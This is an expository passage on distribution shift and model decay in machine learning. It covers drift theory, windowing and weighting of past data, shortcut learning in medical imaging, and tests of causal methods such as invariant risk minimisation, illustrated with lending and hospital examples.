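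A hospital can cause the same problem by buying new software. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on the raw codes to predict deaths in intensive care. In the worst case, AUC fell by 0.29. When they used clinicians' knowledge to map old and new codes for the same measurement onto one concept, the fall was only 0.06. Most of the loss therefore came from the changed codes, which a lookup table could fix.

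Outcomes can change in the same way. The United States paused payments on federal student loans for 43 months from the start of the pandemic, and kept missed payments off credit reports for another year. When reporting resumed, the recorded delinquency rate rose from below 1% to nearly 8% in a single quarter, although many of these borrowers had stopped paying earlier. The pause had also raised the credit scores of borrowers who were already behind, according to another Liberty Street Economics post. A lender that trained a model during those years would have had misleading outcomes, and misleading scores among its features. Tan found a similar problem with mortgages from 2020 and 2021, when lenders let borrowers suspend payments, which changed the meaning of the default labels.

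The new diagnostic codes also produced gradual change. Recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% at the switch, then by a further 23.7% relative to its earlier trend over the next 26 months. Clinicians getting used to the new codes may explain part of the later rise, which a comparison of the months just before and after the switch would have missed.

Americans typically pay down their holiday spending in the first quarter, and in early 2025 credit card balances fell by $29 billion. For a lender that uses card balance as a feature, this is a covariate shift every winter. It may also be concept drift, since a large balance could reflect holiday presents in December and financial trouble in March.

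### Why real shifts mix the kinds

In practice the factors usually move together. Suppose temporary workers rise to 60% of the lender's applicants and their default rate rises from 25% to 35%. Overall default then goes from 13% to 23%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split such a change into two steps, first changing P(X) and then P(Y | X). For the lender, the new mix adds four points (13% to 17%) and the new link adds six (17% to 23%). In the opposite order, the link adds four points and the mix adds six. The total is ten points either way, but the split depends partly on the order. Singh and colleagues apply the method to a model's loss within subgroups, because a small change in the average can hide a large one for some patients.

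*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates out a third category, cases that were rare or absent in training. In one example, a model that predicts employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict, reweighting the old data may help. If similar people have different chances of a job in the two states, the developer needs new labels or better features. If Maryland has kinds of people whom West Virginia lacks, someone has to survey them.

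One cause can change every factor at once. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a hidden variable that influences both features and outcome. For the lender, this could be whether an applicant works in tourism, if tourism jobs are more often temporary and less secure than other jobs with the same type of contract. If more applicants come from tourism, the share of temporary contracts and the overall default rate both rise. The default rate among temporary workers also rises, because a larger share of them now work in a risky industry, though nothing has changed for any individual tourism worker. A lender that recorded industry would see only a covariate shift, which it could correct by weighting, but a lender that records only contract type sees concept drift.

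Missing variables may be why different fields worry about different shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(X), or covariate shift, dominate in computer vision, where people label images consistently, while changes in P(Y | X), or concept drift, are common in tables, which leave out variables that matter. Credit files, job applications and hospital records are all such tables, and whether a shift in them counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends partly on which columns someone chose to keep.

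## What can be proved about learning from a changing past?

If the future can differ from the past in any way, no learning method can guarantee a good result. Theorems that give guarantees therefore assume some limit on the change, and they differ mainly in which limit they assume.

### When nothing limits the change

The best-known negative result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* explains it with an example in which someone predicts, on three successive mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Eight histories are possible. A prediction rule fixes a guess for every possible record, so each of the eight possible patterns of hits and misses occurs in exactly one history. Every rule therefore gets three mornings right in one history, two in three histories,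 one in three, and none in one. Averaged over the eight histories, a rule that expects the past to continue does no better than a rule that expects the opposite.

The average counts all eight histories equally, as if each morning were an independent fair coin toss. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world, so the theorem gives no reason to think that all methods do equally well on loans or hospital records. A weaker statement holds without the averaging. Every method that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another such method does well. In one textbook version, if the training sample covers at most half of the possible cases, every method has some task on which its expected error is above a quarter, although another method makes no errors.

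Standard methods also take as input a family of candidate models, which the developer picks. The lender's family, for instance, has one default rate per contract type. Learning theory can show that a method does about as well as possible within a given family, but the choice of family remains the developer's assumption about the world.

The earlier example of labels that flip overnight while the inputs stay the same also shows a limit on what any method can guarantee. A classifier that errs on 10% of cases if the labels don't flip errs on 90% if they do. The two error rates always add up to 1, so one of them is at least a half. Tossing a coin gives an error rate of a half whether or not the labels flip, so no method can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin toss.

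Assuming covariate shift does not rule out such flips, even though it keeps the link fixed, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In their construction, past cases lie at the odd points on a line and future cases at the even ones, and every past case has the label 0. No simple cut-off on the line can separate the two sets, so the inputs look almost identical. But no point belongs to both sets, so covariate shift holds whether the future labels are all 0 or all 1. For any learning method, at least one of these futures gives an error of a half or more, with probability at least a half. The same problem arises in real files with dozens of features, because few new cases match an old one exactly. The lender's two-contract table avoids it, since every new applicant shares a contract type with hundreds of past borrowers.

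Importance weighting can also make predictions worse. Suppose past cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a single feature, and the outcome is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model can only predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the past is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of cases. Suppose all future cases come from that top tenth. Weighting moves the cut-off up to 1, so the model predicts 1 for all of them. If their outcomes are 1, weighting reduces the error from 100% to zero, and if their outcomes are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues again use alternating points to make both futures consistent with covariate shift. Nobody can tell from the past records and the new inputs which future is coming.

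### A bound on future error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every yes/no model in a given family:

future error ≤ past error + d/2 + λ

Here error is the share of wrong predictions. The term d/2 is the largest change between past and future, over all pairs of models in the family, in the share of cases on which the two models disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of past and future error that any single model in the family achieves. The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating d from a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

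The proof compares the lender's model with that best joint model. The lender's model has a future error no greater than the joint model's future error plus the share of future cases on which the two disagree. That share exceeds the share of past cases on which they disagree by at most d/2. The past share is at most the sum of their past errors, because at least one model is wrong wherever they disagree. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

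A developer can estimate d from inputs alone by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, the same kind of classifier that importance weighting uses. The better it separates them, the larger the distance. This is feasible because d measures only the differences that matter to models in the family. No finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the total difference between two arbitrary distributions.

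The lender cannot estimate the last term, λ, this way. With contract type, the lender has four possible yes/no rules, which predict default for nobody, everybody, temporary workers only or permanent workers only. "Nobody" has the lowest past error, 13%. If the share of temporary workers rises from 40% to 60% and the default rates stay the same, d/2 is 20 points. "Nobody" also has the lowest combined past and future error, 13% + 17%, so λ is 30%. The bound is therefore 13 + 20 + 30 = 63%, although the true future error is 17%. To calculate λ, the lender needed that 17%, which is next year's default rate and the quantity the bound was supposed to limit.

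Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assume that some model does well on both the training data and the data it is used on. This is reasonable for their example, a spam filter for a new user, because people mostly agree about what spam is. It is harder to defend for a lending model after a change in employment law.

Some methods transform the features until past and future inputs look alike, which makes d small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show how this can do harm in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). In their example, past inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and future inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A rule that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both, so λ is zero. A developer then adds 1 to every past input and subtracts 1 from every future one, so that both sets fill the range from 0 to 1. Now d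 is zero, but past cases have label 1 above ½ and future cases have label 1 below it. Every rule's past and future error rates now add up to 1, so a rule that fits the past perfectly is wrong about every future case.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that a small d and a small λ are both necessary in the worst case. They also prove that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition and is redundant once both hold.

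### How much of a slowly changing past to use

A lender's records build up over years. If the distribution changes only a little from one case to the next, recent records are nearly representative of current cases, and the lender has to decide how many to use. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, study this problem for cases that fall into k categories. The lender has four: temporary workers who defaulted or repaid, and permanent workers who defaulted or repaid. The goal is to estimate the current share of each category. Error is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares. This equals the largest error in the estimated probability of any group of categories.

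Suppose the lender uses the most recent r cases. The expected sampling error is at most ½√(k/r), which falls as r grows. If the distribution moves by at most D per case, the oldest case in the window comes from a distribution at most rD away from the current one, so the drift error is at most rD, which grows with r. The total is

B(r) = ½√(k/r) + rD

Setting the derivative to zero gives D = ¼√k × r^(−3/2), and therefore

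r = (√k / 4D)^(2/3)

At this r, the drift error is half the sampling error, and their total is about 1.19 × (kD)^(1/3). With k = 4 and D = 0.0001, √k/(4D) is 5,000, and the best window is 5,000^(2/3), or about 290 cases.

| Cases used | Sampling error, at most | Drift error, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 290 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
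| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

For a lender with 1,000 applicants a year, this D allows the shares to move by up to 0.1 a year, and 290 cases is about three and a half months of files. The bound stays near 0.088 however long the archive is, because including older files would add more error from drift than it removed. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times longer, at about 1,170 cases, and the bound would halve to 0.044. These numbers are cautious because the average case in the window is only half as old as the oldest. A tighter calculation would halve the drift term and allow a window of about 460 cases, but the error would still fall only in proportion to the cube root of D.

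Mazzetto and Upfal prove that in the worst case every method has an error of at least a constant times (kD)^(1/3). They consider a set of possible worlds that are identical until the latest r cases and then drift in different directions. If r is small, the worlds have barely separated, so mistaking one for another adds little error. If r is large, there is enough data to identify the real one. At an intermediate r, the worlds differ enough for a mistake to matter, but there is too little data to tell them apart. With a fixed distribution, by contrast, the error goes to zero as records accumulate.

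The floor on the error depends on changes adding up over time. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a distribution in which a share D of the probability is reshuffled among the categories at every step while the rest stays fixed. Each step is as large as before, but no past distribution is further than D from the current one. Old files are then almost as useful as new ones, and the error can fall to about D.

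Because the lender has to wait for outcomes, the newest file with a known outcome may be 1,000 applicants old. This delay adds as much as 0.1 to the drift error, which raises the bound from 0.088 to about 0.19. The best window is still 290 cases, because the extra term doesn't depend on the window size r.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for r requires D, which a lender rarely knows and cannot easily estimate, since each moment in time supplies only one case. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents an algorithm that does not need D. It starts with the newest case and repeatedly doubles the window, each time comparing the estimates from the latest r and the latest 2r cases. If the two differ by no more than a tolerance based on the possible sampling error, the algorithm accepts the larger window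 and continues. If they differ by more, the older half must come from a noticeably different distribution, and the algorithm stops at r.

The comparison works because the lender only needs to know whether doubling the window would do more harm than good, not how far the past has drifted. With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, apart from a very slowly growing extra term. If nothing has drifted, the algorithm keeps doubling until the archive runs out. The same method works for yes/no classifiers and for linear regression. The constants are large (the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21), so although the theorem shows how the error scales with drift, it does not give a figure that a lender could quote.

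This algorithm also needs the number of categories in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes that requirement by estimating from the data how hard the distribution is to learn. The newer method suits an online shop whose range of products keeps changing, and it gives a smaller error when a few categories account for most cases.

### Weighting old cases instead of discarding them

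A window of the latest 290 cases gives full weight to the 290th and none to the 291st. Researchers have also studied smoother schemes, in which each past case has a weight and the weights add up to 1. Uneven weights make an estimate noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 290 for 290 equal weights.

Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, derive the best weights for past observations when the distribution can shift only by a limited amount each period. In one example with four observations, the weights from newest to oldest were 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 and 0. They also found that triangular weights, which fall in a straight line to zero, did better than windows or exponentially decaying weights across a wide range of problems.

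The average age of the data helps explain why. With an effective sample size of 300, a flat window covers the latest 300 cases, and their average age is 150 cases. Exponential weights with the same effective size give the same average age. Triangular weights over the latest 400 cases also have an effective size of 300, but their average age is about 133, so they give the same sampling noise with less drift.

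Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, instead model the change as many small random disturbances around a common parent distribution. Under this model, some common ways of weighting past data are best in particular circumstances. Pooling all the data is best when sampling noise dominates. When the disturbances dominate, the best weights may go mostly to the newest period or decay exponentially, depending on how the disturbances persist. In both of those cases, every period also keeps a small equal weight because it still carries some information about the parent distribution. The method predicted stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides better than standard weighting schemes did.

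Whether very old files deserve any weight therefore depends on whether the world is moving steadily away from its past or fluctuating around a centre. The model of Jeong and colleagues assumes that a stationary process generates the disturbances, and the user must first remove trends, seasons and identifiable breaks. When old conditions return, weights that only decline with age can be wrong. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) makes this point about the weights that developers give to past test periods when comparing models. On flight-delay data, its weighting of periods by calendar month did no better than equal weights.

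### Why a sudden break defeats these guarantees

The window formula assumes that no single step is larger than D. Suppose temporary and permanent workers swap default rates overnight. The lender's four shares then move by 0.2 in total variation distance between one applicant and the next, so D must be at least 0.2. At D = 0.2, the formula recommends a window of about two cases and gives a bound of 1.1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem explicitly excludes such jumps.

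If the lender knows when the break happened, it can discard the older files and start again. After 100 new outcomes the bound is back to 0.11. The adaptive algorithm would detect the break much later. Detection is easiest when the latest r cases all come after the break and the previous r all come before it. The two estimates then differ by about 0.1, half the size of the break. With the sampling bound used above, the algorithm's tolerance is at least 4/√r, which falls below 0.1 only once r passes 1,600. The lender would probably keep using old files for more than a year and a half, on top of the wait for outcomes. The guarantee still holds because it allows for a constant factor, but it is of little use to a lender that has to set next month's threshold.

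*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) extends the theory to processes with occasional breaks. It splits the extra error of any weighting scheme into a learning error, which depends on the effective sample size, and a drift error, which depends only on the weights and on how the data change. The bound on the learning error holds even for weights chosen by testing on past data. The drift error is harder to control because choosing weights from data requires a further assumption about the future, as *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) notes. One such assumption is that the most recent window is close to what comes next. A break between the last recorded outcome and the next applicant violates this assumption and would not show up in the records. Brock and Nagler call the prediction problem "hopeless" without some assumption that rules out such a break, since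 the next distribution could be unrelated to every earlier one.

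## Which learned correlations last, and can a model be made to rely on them?

A data set contains many correlations, and a single change in the world can break some of them and leave others intact. Theories of drift mostly describe how much the joint distribution of features and outcomes changes as a whole. Developers have therefore tried to predict which correlations will last and to build models on those. They call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere or later.

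### Asthma, X-ray markers and tumour grade

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one data set, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. Without hospital treatment, patients with asthma are in fact much more likely to die.

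The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A held-out test could not have exposed the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care. It would have appeared only once hospitals followed the model and sent asthma patients home without that treatment, so using the model as intended would have caused the concept drift.

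The researchers knew several ways to fix the neural network for asthma, such as training it again without asthma patients. They decided against using the network because they could not see what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, and a network that had picked this up would recommend sending them home. They instead used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could find and change.

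Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, covering 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, and a doctor could read every curve. The model again learned the asthma effect, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may likewise get earlier and more aggressive care. In the conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-based method had no rule about chest pain.

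An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it to show a higher risk. The expert can't determine from the records how much higher, since few of the asthma patients in them went without intensive care.

Models that read chest X-rays can learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. According to *RoentMod*, hospitals, and wards within a hospital, differ both in how their images look and in how many of their patients are ill. A model can then use a sign of the setting, such as the marker that shows the patient's left side, instead of signs of the disease. Pacemakers and tubes can also act as shortcuts.

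Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 300 patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 20 do. A model that only recognises the hospital, and gives every image from the first one the higher of two scores, has an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled images. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, and it would have no basis for ranking images from a third hospital.

In a similar real case, the performance of pneumonia detectors varied substantially between hospital systems, according to a study cited in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained models to recognise the disease from X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues then showed that such models could rely on text markers and on artefacts at the image borders, according to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*.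 A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help. In the two-hospital example, for instance, another 10,000 images from the same hospitals would leave the shortcut as useful as before. Models trained on tissue slides can also easily identify which institution submitted a slide, and they use this to predict how the patient will fare, as UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* reports.

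One check for shortcuts is to cover part of the image and see whether the model still works. *Mask of Truth* did this with several kinds of medical image. The scores on masked chest X-rays were strong evidence of shortcuts. The scores for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of shortcuts, but other analyses suggested that the model might still be using the wrong features. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

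A 2026 paper by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, examined models that predict a tumour's mutations from a microscope image, which would be faster and cheaper than a molecular test. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a model can learn to recognise the instability and predict the BRAF mutation from that. When the researchers tested models only on tumours that shared such a trait, accuracy fell substantially. For certain tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time. Tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, gave around 75%, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning"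 rather than detecting true biology*.

Branson, a co-author at the drug company GSK, compared this to "predicting rain by looking at umbrellas". Umbrellas have long been a good predictor of rain, though. Testing within subgroups shows that a model relies on a correlation, but whether that is dangerous depends on how likely the correlation is to break.

### Do the most accurate models age worst?

If the most accurate models owe their lead to shortcuts, they should lose the most accuracy as time passes. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tests this on three data sets with dated examples. In the first, models predict the recorded sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. In the other two, models predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews (2014–2023) and subject labels from the titles and abstracts of papers on the preprint server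 arXiv (2000–2025).

For each data set, they trained every model on all the data up to a cut-off date, tested it on every period, and repeated this for each possible cut-off. The results form a matrix with a row for each cut-off and a column for each test period. The diagonal holds the scores on held-out cases from the last training period. They measured decay as the average score on the diagonal minus the average score on periods after the cut-off. The table shows results for five of the 21 image models, averaged over five random seeds.

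| Model for yearbook portraits | Last training year | Later years | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 |
| Large residual network | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on other images | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| DINOv3, pretrained on other images | 66% | 58% | 8 |
| Simplest network | 69% | 62% | 7 |

Convolutional networks, including residual networks, build their features from small patches of the image. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the convolutional network's attention narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to the eyes. Holzinger and Colletti argue that such local details best distinguish the sexes within a period but are the first to lose their meaning when hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They conclude that a high score at training time does not guarantee or predict robustness over time.

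Their results for the portraits support a milder conclusion. The convolutional networks had the largest drops in accuracy but still scored highest on later years. Across all 21 image models, accuracy in the last training year and accuracy in later years had a correlation above 0.99, and each extra point in the last training year went with about 0.77 extra points later. Accurate models can also lose more, since a model that only guesses scores 50% in any year. The large convolutional network lost 32% of its advantage over guessing, and the simplest network lost 37%.

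The results also differed widely between cut-offs, which the averages don't show. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost about 17 points on later years, while those trained up to 1978 gained about 5. The portraits of the late 1970s were probably harder to classify than later ones, perhaps because men wore their hair longer. The measure therefore reflects both how the model ages and how hard each year's portraits are to classify.

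On the Amazon reviews, recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest error on reviews from their training period. On average, they also beat a simpler network that ignores word order on later reviews. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, however, the ranking reversed on later reviews. One recurrent network's error rose from 0.79 to 1.07, while the error of the largest simpler network rose only from 0.84 to 0.97. With six months of training data, the recurrent networks may have learned habits of phrasing that did not last.

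On the arXiv labels, the model families all started with an AUC of 97% to 98%, and most lost about 3 points. All the trained models used the same pretrained representation of the text, which already captured each paper's topic, so a more elaborate network had little extra to learn that could improve its predictions or go out of date. Two other pretrained text models lost about 7 points.

Holzinger and Colletti caution that their model families differ in size as well as design, and that the smallest versions of some networks lost less than the larger ones, so they cannot fully separate the effects of size and design. They used three to five random seeds for each model and ran no formal significance tests, so they put more weight on differences between families than on the ranking of individual models.

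The near-perfect correlation among the image models matches an older finding. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, each tested on held-out data and on data from a different distribution. Plotted against each other, on axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, the two scores mostly fell along a straight line. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, a straight line explained 98% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

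The clearest exception was a set of breast tissue slides whose test images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with the same 95% accuracy on hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue, and a model that had learned to recognise the hospital would depend on those differences.

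The line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on data from elsewhere can also slope downwards, so that models that do better on the first do worse on the second. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A model has to use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. This may do little harm on the original data, but it produces errors when those features take different values elsewhere.

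Averages can hide the same pattern. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar examples on which the line breaks down. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to the choice of test sets, which rarely include a shift that makes a shortcut harmful. If so, a rising line is good evidence about gradual change of the kind these data sets contain, but much weaker evidence about a new hospital or a new admission policy. A lender choosing between two models is usually better off with the one that scores better on recent loans, unless it can name a feature whose link to default is about to break.

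### Relationships that survive a change of policy

The asthma problem has a counterpart in economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments cannot use relationships estimated under one policy to predict the effects of another. People adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so the estimates already include its effects. For example, past data may show low unemployment in years of high inflation because firms mistook a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products. If a government then raised inflation on purpose, firms would come to expect it, and the extra jobs would disappear. In the pneumonia project, the equivalent policy was sending asthma patients to intensive care. Lucas proposed modelling things that a new policy does not change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology.

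Causal methods in machine learning also assume that the way an outcome depends on its direct causes stays the same when other things change. For instance, if contract type is the only observed cause of default, a boom in temporary work causes only a covariate shift. This holds only if the change does not affect default directly, as a law forgiving debts would. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, trace the assumption back to econometric work from 1944.

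In 2016, Peters and colleagues turned this assumption into a method called invariant causal prediction. It needs data from several environments, which are settings with different distributions, such as regions, hospitals or years. Suppose the lender has 1,000 files from the North, where 40% of applicants are temporary workers, and 1,000 from the South, where 60% are. In both regions, 25% of temporary workers and 5% of permanent workers default. The files also record whether an applicant came through a broker. In each region, a quarter of temporary workers and a quarter of permanent workers did. Northern brokers advertise to people who are already behind on their bills, and Southern brokers do not.

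The method goes through every possible set of features and checks whether the outcome rates given those features are the same in each environment.

| Features used | Default rates, North | Default rates, South | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | No |
| Broker | 21% with, 10% without | 17% with, 17% without | No |
| Contract | 25% temporary, 5% permanent | 25% temporary, 5% permanent | Yes |
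| Contract and broker | Temporary: 40% with, 20% without. Permanent: 8% with, 4% without | Temporary: 25% either way. Permanent: 5% either way | No |

The method then keeps only the features that appear in every set that passed, which here is contract type. Ordinary training on the pooled files would use both features, because including the broker feature lowers the average loss. The resulting model would predict a 31% default rate for temporary workers who came through a broker and 23% for those who did not. In a third region, where brokers worked only with careful savers, it would rank these two groups in the wrong order.

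Under the method's assumptions, the features it keeps are very likely to be direct causes of the outcome, although it may miss some causes. The assumptions are that the environments do not change how the outcome depends on its causes, and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its observed causes. The environments also have to differ. If the two regions had the same mix of contracts and the same kind of brokers, all four sets would pass, including the empty one, and the method would keep no features. With few files, an unstable set may also pass because the statistical test is too weak to reject it.

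Choosing among recorded columns makes little sense for an image, where no single pixel is a cause of anything. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore has the model learn its own features. The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. R^e is the average loss in environment e. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the definition, the prediction is invariant if one and the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment. Training then looks for the most accurate pair that meets this condition:

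minimise the sum of R^e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments, subject to w minimising R^e(w ∘ Φ) in each of them

For the lender, a Φ that keeps both features fails the condition, because the best w uses the broker in the North but ignores it in the South. A Φ that keeps neither also fails, because the best constant prediction is 13% in one region and 17% in the other. A Φ that keeps only the contract passes, because the best predictions are 25% and 5% in both regions.

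Solving this exactly is hard, because each candidate Φ needs its own search for the best classifier in every environment. The practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty for each environment, equal to the squared slope of that environment's loss with respect to w. If the slope is zero, slightly rescaling the predictions would not improve them in that environment. This is a weaker check than the original condition, and later work found major cases where the method fails.

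Both methods assume that whatever stayed constant across the training environments will stay constant in the next one. If brokers in the North and the South had behaved alike, the data would not have led either method to drop the broker. The developer therefore has to supply training environments in which the shortcut varies, which usually requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

### How the causal methods did in tests

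*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods meant to produce models that work in new settings, including invariant risk minimisation, on a range of image data sets. The models were trained on several environments and tested on one they had never seen. No method was systematically better than ordinary training on the pooled data.

Nastl and Hardt then tested the causal idea on 16 prediction tasks with tables of personal data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used the research literature to sort each task's features. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be influenced by it. A broader "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, including those the outcome may also influence. For predicting a diabetes diagnosis, they classified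 education and past smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models on each set of features, using data from some groups of people or places, and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, for instance, the groups differed by race. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the familiar groups and in the new ones. Accuracy fell at least as much for the causal models between familiar and new groups. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new groups. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, which Nastl and Hardt could run on half of the tasks, typically did no better than standard models trained on one of the causal sets.

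One reason is that the causal sets leave out a lot. For predicting deaths in hospital, the full data had 7,491 features and the strict causal set had five. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict causal theory, because the theory's assumptions probably don't hold in such data. The theory's main guarantee also concerns the worst case. A model based on the true causes has the smallest maximum error when the other variables may change by any amount, but other models can do better when those variables change only a little.

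Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at the three tasks where the causal models lagged furthest behind. Many of the features labelled causal were the ones whose link to the outcome differed most between groups. In the income prediction task, these included place of birth and race. Many of the non-causal features hardly shifted. A true causal mechanism should be stable, so either the labels were wrong or hidden variables were distorting the links. Machlanski and colleagues therefore see the study as evidence that the assumptions fail in these data, not as a test of whether causal features transfer better when those assumptions hold.

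This objection is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to help developers. Nastl and Hardt chose causal features from published research and expert advice, as a careful hospital or bank would have to, and they found that mislabelling any single feature would not change their results. If careful researchers cannot find the stable features this way, the theory's guarantee is of little use for such data.

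Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial example in which causal features win. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, and s is the strength of the non-causal link. They trained with s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all features was better, and when s changed to −1, the model with only x was better. The same formula shows where one overtakes the other. Suppose the features in r are independent of x and of one another, have a variance of 1, and have coefficients whose squares add up to 1. With plenty of training data, the model with all features then has an extra squared error of (1 − s)² in the new setting, because it still expects the old strength. The model with only x has an extra error of s², because it ignores the link altogether.

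| Strength of the non-causal link in the new setting | Extra error, all features | Extra error, causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 1 | 0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 4 | 1 |

The model with all features does better as long as the non-causal link keeps more than half of its strength. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, in which causal features did better only after a strong shift. It also helps to explain the umbrellas. A correlation can be worth using without being causal or perfectly stable, and it is unlikely to lose half its strength in an ordinary year. But if it reverses, the damage is much greater than the benefit it gave before.

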